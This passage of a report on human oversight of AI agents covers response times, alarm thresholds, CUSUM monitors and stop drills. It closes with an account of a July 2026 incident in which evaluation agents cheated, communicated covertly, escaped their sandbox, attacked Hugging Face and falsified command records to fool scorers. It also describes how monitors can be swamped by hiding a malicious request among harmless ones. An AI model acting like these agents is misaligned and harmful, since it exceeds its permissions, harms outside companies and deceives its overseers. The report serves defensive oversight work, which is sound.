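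That 6 seconds is a difference between two averages, and nobody measured how long drivers took to gain adequate control. In eight of the ten experiments, the recommended time was the longest one tested, so a longer time might have worked better. However, Liang and colleagues note that a driver may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways, also sets rules for when drivers don't respond. After signalling the driver to take over, the car must normally wait at least 10 seconds before slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on. If a crash is imminent, it must act by itself without waiting.

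The car must therefore be able to keep driving safely while it waits. At 30 m/s it travels 300 m in 10 seconds, and braking at 4 m/s² takes another 112.5 m. A software agent can often wait safely more easily, because a gate can keep holding the call if nobody answers.

Pausing the agent first also gives the overseer more time to understand the situation. An overseer needs to know very little to pause an agent, but much more to decide which payments to cancel. If pausing is safe, only the decision to pause has to come before the last safe moment. If the overseer must take over the agent's work immediately, as a driver does, they must also understand that work before then.

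### Attention, trust and tiredness

People find it hard to keep watching for something that rarely happens, and their attention soon slips. In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a blank clock face for two hours and report the occasional jump that was twice as long as usual. They missed roughly 15% of these double jumps in the first half-hour and more than 25% in the second.

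Giving an overseer a second task can speed up or slow down their response. Zeeb and colleagues describe a simulator study in which a second task helped drivers of automated cars respond faster to an emergency but slowed people who were driving manually. The researchers attributed the faster responses to the task keeping people alert when the automation left them with too little to do. This is consistent with the 1.33-second delay from holding a phone, because a task can keep someone awake and still occupy their hands. A company should therefore test overseers during their normal work, including quiet shifts.

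*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated aid even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. In 1999, Linda Skitka and colleagues gave students a simulated flying task. Some had a computer that usually alerted them to important events. When the computer missed events that their instruments showed, these students responded to only about 60% of them, while students without the computer responded to about 97%. Those with the computer also followed bad advice that their instruments contradicted. Similarly, an overseer who relies on a monitor may assume that nothing is wrong when it raises no alert.

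Skills can fade too. TinyFish, which builds web agents, cites a study at four endoscopy centres. After doctors had regularly used AI assistance, their detection rate for adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so other changes could explain some of the drop.

*Approval fatigue* means that people approve requests with less and less thought because they get so many. Anthropic found that 0.8% of tool calls looked irreversible, so a person who had to approve every call would see about 125 requests for each one that looked irreversible. At 10 seconds each, those requests would take about 21 minutes to approve, and most of the irreversible calls would be legitimate, such as emails the company wanted to send.

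Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code shifted away from approvals. This fits this account but doesn't prove it, because those users might have tired of the requests or might have learned which tasks the agent does well. Researchers could tell the difference by inserting requests that users ought to refuse and counting how many of them users approve.

An overseer who stops to check may have a lot to read. TinyFish also cites a field study of 86 agent systems in commercial use, in which 68% ran for ten steps or fewer before a person intervened. If the record of each step is 100 words long and the overseer reads 240 words a minute, a typical speed for an adult, reading the record of ten steps takes just over four minutes.

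| Steps in the record | Time to read it once |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4 minutes |
| 50 | 21 minutes |
| 200 | 83 minutes |

Code and error messages may take longer to understand than ordinary prose, while an experienced overseer can skip routine steps. A summary would help, but the agent shouldn't write it alone, because in tests by Liu and colleagues, agents sometimes took an action and then claimed they hadn't.

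### One overseer and many agents

An overseer who responds quickly to one agent may be slow when supervising 20, because requests have to wait their turn. Suppose each agent asks for help once an hour and each request takes 3 minutes, on average. Twenty agents would need 60 minutes of attention every hour, leaving the overseer no spare time. Nineteen would need only 57 minutes, but requests that arrive while the overseer is busy would still have to wait.

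If the requests arrive at random and their lengths vary widely, the standard formula for a single queue is:

average wait = average handling time × *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*)

Here *ρ* is the share of the overseer's time that the requests take up.

| Agents | Share of time busy | Average wait | Chance of waiting over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 3 minutes | 9% |
| 16 | 80% | 12 minutes | 41% |
| 18 | 90% | 27 minutes | 64% |
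| 19 | 95% | 57 minutes | 80% |

The nineteenth agent adds only 3 minutes of work an hour but 30 minutes to the average wait, because an overseer who is nearly always busy has little time to catch up after several requests arrive together.

If every request took exactly 3 minutes, the average waits would be half as long, but they would still grow without limit as the overseer approached full load. Waits could be longer than the table shows if a broken service caused many agents to ask for help at once.

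Waiting does little harm if a gate is holding the agent's call. If the agent or vehicle keeps moving, a request may be useless unless someone is free immediately. Hickert, Li and Wu (2021), in *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, use a different formula for this case:

share of requests that nobody can take = (*A*ᵏ/*k*!) / (1 + *A* + *A*²/2! + … + *A*ᵏ/*k*!)

Here *k* is the number of overseers and *A* is the average number who would be busy if someone were always free to take each request. For one overseer with 10 agents, *A* is 0.5, and a third of requests go unanswered. If ten overseers share 100 agents, the workload per person is the same, but only 1.8% of requests go unanswered. With 20 overseers and 200 agents, 0.2% do. Sharing works because the overseers are unlikely to all be busy at once, but it requires each overseer to be able to understand any of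 the agents.

### Calling a person only when a collision is possible

Hickert and colleagues applied this formula to remote supervisors who help self-driving cars merge onto a highway. They first estimated how many cars one person could supervise if every merge needed help. They assumed a 15-mile highway trip at 50 mph, which takes 18 minutes and includes one merge that occupies the supervisor for a minute. One person could then supervise 18 cars on highways. Only about a third of American driving is on highways, so they raised the estimate to 52 cars overall. They also give a figure of 66 elsewhere in the paper.

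These ratios are calculated as if each merge begins just as the last one ends. If merges happened at random, a lone supervisor with 18 cars on the highway would be unavailable for half of the merges. Even a team of 100 with 18 cars per person would miss about 8%.

Hickert and colleagues mainly propose calling a supervisor only when a collision is possible. The car checks whether both it and a vehicle already on the highway could reach the merge point within the time a person needs to take over. Like the rule for following distances, this check assumes that each vehicle might accelerate as hard as it can during that time. They set the takeover time at 5 to 8 seconds, based on an earlier study. A vehicle at 25 m/s that can accelerate at 2 m/s² could cover 150 m in 5 seconds and 264 m in 8. Slower supervisors therefore get more calls, because the system must call them while the vehicles are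 still further from the merge point. The extra calls make supervisors less likely to be free.

The number of calls to supervisors also depends on whether the cars share information and cooperate. If a car shares its planned route, a merging car has fewer possible positions to allow for. A cooperative car can also slow down to open a gap, though this holds back the vehicles behind it. When 30% of vehicles were self-driving, the same team of supervisors could cover 99.9999% of the merges that needed help if the cars cooperated, but just over 90% if they didn't. With cooperation, each supervisor could also handle more cars as self-driving cars became more common.

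These results come from equations and were not tested with human supervisors. The calculation assumes that traffic flows freely in a single lane and that requests for help arrive independently. A rainstorm or network failure could break the second assumption by causing hundreds of cars to request help at once. That would matter far more than the one merge in a million that the calculation leaves uncovered.

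The 99.9999% figure is also the chance that a supervisor is free, not that the merge is safe. Each supervisor spends 15 to 60 seconds on a merge, including the time to understand the situation, but the calculation leaves out the chance that they take over too late or steer badly. If one supervisor in 100 needed longer than the 8 seconds allowed, late responses would be about 10,000 times as common as unanswered requests. Many of those late responses would do no harm, though, because the rule calls for help whenever a collision is merely possible.

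The same rule could reduce the number of calls about a software agent. In the practice alarms, people responded within 31 minutes 95% of the time, so the company needn't call anyone about the payments agent while the agent is too far from its spending limit to exceed it in 31 minutes.

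## Setting the alarm threshold

If the monitor calls a person only about the payments agent's spending limit, it makes fewer calls because the limit is a definite figure. Most warning signs are less clear, so someone has to decide how suspicious a situation must look before the monitor calls a person.

### The cost of stopping and the cost of harm

In the simplest case, an overseer should stop the agent when:

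probability of harm × cost of harm > cost of stopping

Suppose an agent's batch of payments might contain duplicates. If it does and nobody stops the agent, the company loses $20,000. Stopping the agent to check costs $1,000 in late fees and staff time, whether or not anything is wrong. The company should stop the agent if the probability of duplicates is above 5%.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) applies the same reasoning to an agent deciding whether to ask for help. If a mistake is four times as bad as asking, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 75% sure of being right. An agent that overestimates its accuracy by 20 percentage points will act even when its real chance of being right is only 55%. Acting is then, on average, 1.8 times as bad as asking.

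One study tested eight models on predictions about hotel bookings, loans, offensive comments and films, and told each model how accurate a simple prediction rule was in that case. Two models usually acted once the accuracy was above about 54%, while four others still usually asked for help at 90%. A model's size didn't predict its threshold. When GPT-5-mini knew how serious a mistake would be and had more time to reason, it decided correctly whether to ask 87% of the time, up from 65%. These were mostly small models making one-off predictions, so the figures may not apply to current agents on long tasks. But a company that lets an agent choose when to ask should first measure the agent's threshold.

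The cost rule also assumes that stopping works. If a person has to approve the stop, the company should multiply the left-hand side by the chance that they make the right decision in time. That chance can be low. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. When Anthropic inserted a dangerous command into the coding sessions of 1,053 paid testers, the testers caught it only 13.6% of the time. If the payments reviewer were no better, asking them would be worthwhile only when the probability of duplicates was above 37%. Improving the review might then help more than adjusting the threshold.

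### When waiting for evidence helps

An overseer can also wait for more information. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the batch contains duplicates, and a supplier can confirm within ten minutes whether it does. Stopping the batch now costs $1,000, and letting it go through costs $2,000 on average. If the company can still stop the batch after hearing from the supplier, waiting costs only $100 on average, because there is a 90% chance it won't need to stop the batch.

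If the bank sends the batch before the supplier replies, waiting costs the same $2,000 as doing nothing. More generally, the average cost of waiting is $2,000 − $1,900*q*, where *q* is the chance that a later stop would still work. Waiting therefore beats stopping now only if *q* is above about 53%. At a 10% risk, an overseer with hours left can reasonably wait, but one who is about to lose the chance to intervene should stop the batch.

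An agent's recent mistakes are a reason to intervene sooner. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that misreads a failed test and edits the wrong file. The edit produces misleading output, which makes the agent's next mistake more likely. The researchers tested predictions on 78 recorded coding sessions containing 52 errors, and the predictions were better when they took account of earlier errors. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the error labels were provisional and the researchers had selected the sessions.

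Yan and colleagues also include a penalty for each handover between agent and person, which discourages switching back and forth. They assume in their calculation that the overseer learns of every error immediately, but note that if detection is slow, errors can accumulate before anyone takes over.

### Adding up weak evidence

One unusual action may mean little, but several can be strong evidence. The standard way to combine them is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which Page introduced in 1954. The monitor keeps a score *S* and updates it after each observation *x*:

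*S*ₜ = max{ 0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + ln( *f*₁(*x*ₜ) / *f*₀(*x*ₜ) ) }

Here *f*₀ is the probability of that observation while the agent is working normally, and *f*₁ is its probability once the agent has gone wrong. The monitor raises the alarm when the score reaches a threshold *h*.

Suppose an agent normally touches files outside its assigned folder in 10% of its actions, but in 50% once it has lost track of its task. Each outside action adds ln(0.5/0.1), or 1.61, to the score, and each inside action subtracts 0.59. The score tends to stay near zero while the agent works normally, then rises by about 0.5 per action on average once the agent loses track of its task. The score can't go below zero, so a long record of good behaviour doesn't hide a later change.

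These scores are in nats, a unit of evidence based on natural logarithms. Half a nat multiplies the odds that something is wrong by about 1.65.

*Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) gives a rule for choosing the threshold *h*. If *h* is ln(*n*), the average gap between false alarms is at least *n* observations. For one false alarm per million actions, *h* is therefore ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8. The average delay is roughly *h* divided by the evidence per action, here 13.8/0.5, or about 28 actions.

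| Average actions between false alarms | Threshold | Average delay | At one action every 20 s | At one action a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 14 actions | 5 minutes | 14 seconds |
| 1 million | 13.8 | 28 actions | 9 minutes | 28 seconds |
| 1 billion | 20.7 | 41 actions | 14 minutes | 41 seconds |

Making false alarms a thousand times rarer adds only 14 actions to the delay. Weak evidence lengthens the delay far more. If each action gave 0.05 nats of evidence instead of 0.5, the delay at the middle setting would be about 276 actions.

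Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, illustrate the tradeoff between detection speed and false alarms with a change too small to see by eye. The change began at observation 500, and CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detected it 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner but would have caused a false alarm at observation 112. They also note that when false alarms must be very rare, no method can have a much shorter worst-case average delay than CUSUM.

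The 28-action figure depends on several assumptions:

- The company knows how often each observation occurs both before and after the agent goes wrong.
- Each observation is independent of the earlier ones. If the agent opens the same outside file ten times in a row, the monitor may count one piece of evidence ten times.
- The change is sudden and lasts until the alarm.
- An average is good enough. Some alarms will take much longer than 28 actions.

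The first assumption is the easiest to get wrong. If an agent that has gone wrong touches outside files in only 20% of its actions, instead of the expected 50%, the score falls by 0.15 per action on average. The alarm then sounds only after a long, unlikely run of actions that touch outside files, and the average delay grows to more than a thousand actions. *Many Steps into One* (2026) notes that most analyses of CUSUM with a mistaken model assume that the score still rises after the change, so their results don't cover this case.

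In tests on language models, detection has been much slower than the theoretical minimum. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, looked for the first made-up token in 2,700 generated texts, with a limit of one false alarm per 100 tokens on average. The theoretical minimum delay was about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors caught the start of fewer than a third of the made-up passages, and took 11 to 13 tokens to do so. Including the misses, the average delay was 56 to 66 tokens. The false-alarm limit was also generous, since it allowed about one false alarm in a typical text of about 120 tokens.

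Itkin found that the detector's score captured less than a quarter of the evidence the theory predicted. If the same were true of the file monitor, its delay would grow from 28 actions to about 124, or 41 minutes at one action every 20 seconds.

A CUSUM score isn't a probability, so an overseer can't use it directly in the cost rule. Shiryaev's method, which Xie, Zou and colleagues also describe, updates the probability that the change has already happened, but it requires an estimate of how often agents go wrong. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong before each action. Three outside actions in a row raise the probability from zero to 0.5%, then 2.9%, then 13.5%. If an agent that has gone wrong is certain to cause the $20,000 loss, the overseer should stop it after the third action under the 5% rule. CUSUM with a threshold of 13.8 would take nine in a row to trigger an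 alarm. A company that chooses its threshold only to avoid false alarms may respond much later than its own costs justify.

### Why most alarms about rare dangers are false

When a single action can cause the harm, the monitor has to evaluate each action separately. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are dangerous. Suppose also that its monitor detects 95% of the dangerous actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It will raise nine or ten correct alarms a day and about 1,000 false ones. At five minutes each, the false alarms take about 83 hours to review, which is a day's work for more than ten people.

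| Harmless actions wrongly flagged | False alarms a day | Hours to review them | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 83 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 8 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 0.8 | 49% |

Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would find one more dangerous action every two days and leave the reviewers' workload almost unchanged.

The 83 hours of review may still be worth paying for. At $60 an hour, the company would spend about $530 for each dangerous action the monitor flags, which is worthwhile if each would cause a $20,000 loss. But reviewers who see a hundred false alarms for every real one may stop looking carefully. If they recognised only 13.6% of the real ones, as in Anthropic's test, the company would spend about $3,900 for each one caught, and more than eight of the ten dangerous actions would get through.

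More alarms can make a system less safe. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first 25 requests and then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. The test used 125 actions, most chosen to be hard to judge. When the monitor sent every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. At the best setting, the monitor sent 64% of the actions, and 42% of the dangerous ones got through.

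An attacker could exploit this by hiding a malicious request among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success against a monitor that sent most routine actions for review. The attack had no chance against a monitor that sent about a quarter of routine actions until there were about 100 harmless actions.

These results follow from the assumed decline in attention, which Turan didn't measure. Anthropic's test supports the direction of that decline, since testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts caught the dangerous command only about 5% of the time. It also suggests that real reviewers start out far less reliable than the simulated one.

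One way to reduce false alarms is to have a second, slower check examine whatever the first one flags. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic check designed to replace most permission prompts. The blog gu-log (2026) reports that the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full check flagged only 0.4%. At a million harmless actions a day, that would still mean 4,000 false alarms.

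The security company Backslash Security reports that the check missed 17% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. That figure is based on only 52 examples, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In a separate stress test, besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the check missed 81% of actions that exceeded the agent's authority and wrongly blocked 20% of the others. In Anthropic's test with paid testers, it caught the dangerous command 89% of the time. A monitor's error rates depend heavily on the actions in the test, so a company should measure them on its own agents' work.

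A monitor can keep alarms to a manageable number even at a large scale. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents examined tens of millions of runs in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, or roughly seven a day. Many of these alerts came from OpenAI's own tests. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but nobody knows how many cases both missed. The monitor examined actions only after the agents had taken them.

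### How far ahead a monitor should look

A monitor that predicts an agent's actions also needs a setting for how far ahead it predicts. In the braking example, the driver needs the alarm 4 seconds before the car would hit the obstacle at a steady 20 m/s, which leaves 2 seconds to respond. If the monitor predicts 3 seconds ahead, the alarm comes 1 second too late, while predicting 10 seconds ahead triggers it 6 seconds early, often for obstacles the car would have avoided anyway.

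Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, varied this setting in a driving simulator. Each car had to pass certain checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and finish on a limited fuel budget. Tsai and Hariri introduced faults into the planner's commands, such as skipping a checkpoint. The monitor predicted the result of each command a set number of steps ahead. If it predicted a crash or a failed mission, it replaced the command with one to slow down and stay in lane.

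| Steps ahead | Missions completed with faults | Replacements per run with faults | Good commands rejected without faults | Missions completed without faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 16.8 | 1% | 83% |
| 2 | 54% | 15.4 | 2% | 67% |
| 4 | 72% | 5.2 | 8% | 83% |
| 6 | 73% | 5.5 | 11% | 67% |
| 8 | 73% | 5.5 | 2% | 100% |

Looking four steps ahead instead of two made a large difference, but looking further added almost nothing. Short lookaheads also led to more interventions, probably because the interventions came when the mission was already hard to save.

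Tsai and Hariri prefer a four-step prediction, but eight steps did at least as well on nearly every measure in the table. The results without faults are too uneven to settle the question. Every completion rate is a multiple of one-sixth, which suggests that each setting had only about six runs. In all 30 of the failed runs they analysed, the monitor had started the fallback, which then failed to save the mission. A better fallback might therefore help more than a longer prediction.

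### How long an agent can run unattended

Some systems get worse gradually, for example because the work changes and the agent's training no longer fits it. The time until someone must check on such a system is the acceptable loss in quality divided by the rate of loss. Akintoye and Harrow used the same kind of calculation for the chemical plant.

Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, gives this formula for a chain of AI systems that check one another's work:

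unattended time = (*C* − *p* − *λH*) / *μ*

Here *C* is the best quality the chain can sustain, and *p* is the lowest quality its owner will accept. *H* is the complexity of the workflow in bits, *λ* is the quality lost per bit, and *μ* is the quality lost per unit of time.

Azevedo applied it to a reconstructed software project in which one system wrote code, another reviewed it and three more tested it. The best sustainable quality was 0.86 and the minimum was 0.75. Subtracting 0.046 for complexity left a margin of 0.064. Quality fell by 0.012 per unit of time, so the project could run unattended for about 5.3 units.

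In simulations, doubling the rate of loss halved the unattended time, as the formula predicts. But the formula overestimated the unattended time by about 20%, so a predicted 5.3 units would really be about 4.4. The simulations used the same assumptions as the formula, so they don't show how well it works on a real project.

The result is also an average time. Under the formula's assumptions, quality falls below the minimum earlier than that in more than half of cases, so the owner should check well before then. The owner also needs to measure quality before anyone corrects the work. In the software project, corrections raised the reviewing system's success rate from 0.62 to 0.90, so someone who saw only the corrected work could miss a serious decline.

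The formula can help a company decide how often to inspect routine work. It can't protect against a single disastrous action.

### Choosing the first response

Once a company knows the time remaining and its overseers' response times, it can decide what should happen first when the monitor detects danger:

1. If the slow end of the human response times fits within the time remaining, call a person.
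2. If it doesn't, have the software hold the agent automatically, and let a person decide afterwards what to do.
3. If no automatic hold is safe, require a person's approval beforehand or don't give the agent that capability.

The response time includes detection, so a CUSUM monitor that takes 9 minutes to raise the alarm uses almost half of a 20-minute limit.

The cost rule also determines how slow a response overseers should plan for. Suppose one alarm in ten is real, a late response to a real alarm costs $20,000, and an automatic hold costs $100 in delayed work. Calling a person without a hold is then cheaper on average only if fewer than 5% of responses are late. In the practice alarms for the payments agent, 10% of responses took longer than 20 minutes, so an alarm raised 20 minutes before harm becomes unavoidable should trigger a hold before a person is called.

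| Situation | Time remaining | Slow human response | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payments agent makes a mistake at noon | 4 hours 50 minutes | 31 minutes | Call a person |
| The payments agent makes a mistake at 16:30 | 20 minutes | 31 minutes | Hold the unsent payments, then call a person |
| An agent tries to delete the only copy of a file | None once the call runs | 31 minutes | Hold the call, then ask a person |
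| An agent controls a reactor in which freezing the valves could raise the pressure | 2 minutes | 10 minutes | Approve the procedure beforehand, or withhold control of the valves |

The reactor times are invented, and the file example assumes the same response time as the payments example. The second row works only if the bank can hold payments automatically.

A hold may have its own deadline. If the company holds its payments overnight, it may owe late fees or leave a supplier unable to pay its staff. The company therefore needs to work out a new last safe moment for the hold and check that a person can decide before then.

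*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring human approval for every irreversible action, and *A2H* (2026), a proposed standard for how agents contact people, marks such actions as needing approval. The rule is simple and doesn't depend on a monitor noticing anything wrong. But if 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's study of tool calls, a company whose agents take a million actions a day would have 8,000 requests to review, which would take about 22 hours even at 10 seconds each. The company would do better to require approval only for irreversible actions that could cause serious harm, and limit the rest in other ways, such as by restricting whom an agent can email.

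Approval also doesn't help when an action can't wait for it, such as opening a reactor's relief valve within seconds. The company should let the plant's existing safety system control that valve.

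## Checking response times in drills and real incidents

A plan to hold the unsent payments within 20 minutes is a guess until someone tests it. In a *stop drill*, a company sets up a harmless version of a dangerous situation, lets its overseers respond, and measures how long they take to stop everything the agent started.

### Timing the end of everything the agent started

Suppose the company with the payments agent runs a drill at 16:30. An engineer connects the agent to a test account at the bank and gives it invoices it has already paid. Response time starts when the first duplicate payment appears in the records, even if the monitor misses it. The company doesn't tell the overseers when the drill will happen, because people respond faster when they expect an alarm.

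An overseer notices the duplicates and orders a stop. The engineer then records when each of these things ends:

| What has to end | How the engineer checks | Minutes after the first sign |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own run | The server lists no such program | 9 |
| A second agent that it started to match invoices | The server lists no such program | 11 |
| Payments waiting at the bank | The bank lists them as cancelled | 21 |
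| A job that resubmits rejected payments every hour | The scheduler no longer lists it | 24 |
| The agent's bank login | The bank refuses a test login | 34 |

Someone who watched only the agent would record 9 minutes, but the response took 34. The company failed the drill, because the bank sends payments at 17:00, and until 17:04 any program with the login could have submitted another one. (The limit is 17:00 here, not 16:50, because the drill includes the ten minutes that cancelling takes.)

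Making the list is the hardest part. The company can start by recording every program the agent launches during normal work, every login it uses and every action it schedules for later. After the drill, the engineer should keep watching the test account for at least a day, in case the agent left behind a job that runs only at midnight.

A reasonable definition of passing has four conditions:

- everything on the list ended before the harm would have happened
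- nothing started again afterwards
- the stop didn't cause serious damage of its own
- the overseers made the right decision from the evidence they had.

Drills need to include some false alarms, because if every drill involved a real fault, overseers could pass by stopping the agent at every alert. A late stop is a failure even if the agent happened to do nothing harmful in the meantime.

As with the practice alarms, passing a few times proves little. The company can test the technical part of the response much more often than the human part by having a script order a stop every night and work through the list. If the technical part alone takes 25 minutes, even an instant decision by the overseer won't meet a 20-minute limit.

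### The July 2026 intrusion

The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is an unusually well-documented case of people stopping agents too late. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use a given software flaw to obtain a hidden piece of data. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Many of the tasks were probably impossible, since OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 had not been solved by any model. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some used Artifactory, an internal service for installing software, to leave each other messages and reach the internet.

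OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the times below, in UTC.

| When | What happened | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | OpenAI describes no stop |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and a message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
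| 4–5 July | Agents' activity made Artifactory crash, and after a second alert staff found that someone had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running by 01:16 on 6 July |
| 7 July | The repairs were in place | OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reached the internet | No response |
| 10 July, 09:41 | Agents found working Hugging Face credentials | No response |
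| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtained the first confidential data from Hugging Face | No effective response |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents ran their first commands on its servers | No effective response |
| 13 July | Agents copied Hugging Face's source code | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
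| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool detected unusual activity in OpenAI's systems | Staff investigated, and began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence that its agents had attacked Hugging Face | It told Hugging Face, blocked ExploitGym and cut the agents' network access |

On 27 June, the tool detected a problem. Staff investigated and correctly traced it to agents that were using a message board to move through the network, but the staff then let the run continue. They would still have scored well in a drill that measured only how quickly they opened the alert.

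Staff stopped the agents' access on 5 July, but the knowledge gained a week earlier had not reached everyone who needed it. OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of the message board. OpenAI's repairs closed the route agents had used to gain administrator control, but agents soon found another way out.

On 19 July, responders made the first stop 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. Agents had read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, by 14:43, which was 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert. An agent created an administrator account at 16:48, and staff didn't delete it until 00:55 the next morning. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the main model's family, then found one more version running and shut it down on 29 July.

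### Comparing the three accounts

Hugging Face separately reconstructed the attack from its own records and from logs on an outside computer that the agents had used. It counted about 17,600 actions between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, according to its summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). This is consistent with the more than 17,000 recorded events that the company reported on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

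The count starts two days before the agents got into Hugging Face, so it includes actions taken before they were inside the company. According to the daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), about 12,700 of the actions took place from 11 July onward. OpenAI's time for the first data theft and Hugging Face's time for the last action are 57.6 hours apart, which is consistent with Hugging Face's statement, quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, that the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside.

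The third account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. Their times for the discovery of the credentials, the first data theft and the first commands were within a few minutes of OpenAI's. They also found that about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files through the main message board, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack. None of these figures can confirm the 17,600, because they count different things.

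Hugging Face's agreement is stronger evidence than METR's, because OpenAI supplied METR's data. METR also had to reconstruct many of the times and rely on AI agents for much of the analysis, and it caught those agents making mistakes.

On 9 July, agents took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and then used it as a base. They were running commands there by 04:01, according to noze's summary of the Hugging Face timeline, but OpenAI puts the first commands at 08:30. To protect that customer, someone might therefore have had to act about four and a half hours earlier than OpenAI's report suggests.

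Hugging Face's first disclosure does not give the hour when the company detected the attack or cut off access, so its response time is unclear. According to noze, several of the company's security tools had picked up signals, but nobody combined them or raised the priority of the alerts during the attack.

### Which stop would have prevented which harm

A single incident can have many last safe moments, one for each harm. The table assumes that a stop reached every agent involved and stayed in force.

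| Stop in force | What it would have prevented | What it was too late to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| From 27 June | The Artifactory crash, and everything after it | Administrator control of Artifactory, which agents gained on 26 June |
| From 7 July, by not restarting | The takeover of the Modal customer's application and the whole attack on Hugging Face | The Artifactory crash |
| Before 04:38 on 11 July | Any theft of data from Hugging Face's servers | The takeover of the Modal customer's application |
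| Before 16:07 on 11 July | Commands on Hugging Face's servers, and the spread through its network | Theft of the first server credentials |
| Before 00:50 on 13 July | The copying of Hugging Face's source code | Theft of many credentials and some private data |
| Before 14:43 on 19 July | The reading of OpenAI's 956 secrets | The whole attack on Hugging Face |

The first row depends most on the assumption that the stop would have lasted. OpenAI interrupted the agents on 5 July, repaired the flaw it had found and restarted the run two days later. The first agents in METR's records began around 21:00 on 7 July, and according to OpenAI's timeline, agents were on the internet about three hours later. If OpenAI had stopped the run on 27 June, made similar repairs and restarted it, the attack might have happened earlier.

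The restart was therefore the best chance to prevent the attack. Nobody had to react quickly while the evaluations were paused, and another week of checks would only have delayed them. A company should require approval to restart an agent, and should first test whether the agent can repeat what it did before the stop.

Even after the restart, there was time for a person to act. Agents had internet access for more than three days, and working credentials for 19 hours, before they stole anything from Hugging Face. Almost another 11 and a half hours passed before they ran commands on its servers. Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that most of the 17,600 actions failed, so a monitor could have noticed thousands of unsuccessful attempts. Individual reaction time, which is measured in seconds for drivers and pilots, had little to do with the outcome.

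### Drills with many agents

Stopping 1,000 agents is much harder than stopping one. If each agent has a 99.9% chance of stopping in time, and the chances are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one does not. For a 95% chance of stopping them all, each agent needs a 99.995% chance of stopping in time. In practice, failures often have a common cause, such as a server that never receives the stop order, so a drill should run as many agents at once as the company does.

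At about 01:30 on 12 July, during the attack, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that something outside the agents ended their runs. All eleven agents that its analysis identified as the most important coordinators had stopped by early that day. Activity fell sharply, but the remaining agents still got into Hugging Face's private network that evening and copied its source code after midnight. A drill that stops 95% of the agents, or all the leaders, therefore still fails if any remaining agent can cause the harm.

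Agents can also leave things behind for other agents to use. METR found that some had set up programs to send information to the message board after their own runs ended. On 19 July, a different OpenAI model in a separate test found key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator control. After a drill, engineers should start a new agent and see whether it can continue from where the others stopped. If it can, stopping the earlier agents did not remove the danger.

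The agent's own record isn't enough to confirm that it has stopped. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, METR found that agents had made the record of a command differ from what the computer ran. These were small experiments, aimed at fooling the automatic scorer rather than people. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the two mean different logs. An engineer can avoid the problem by checking from outside the agent, for example by trying a revoked password.

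### Drills when people or tools are missing

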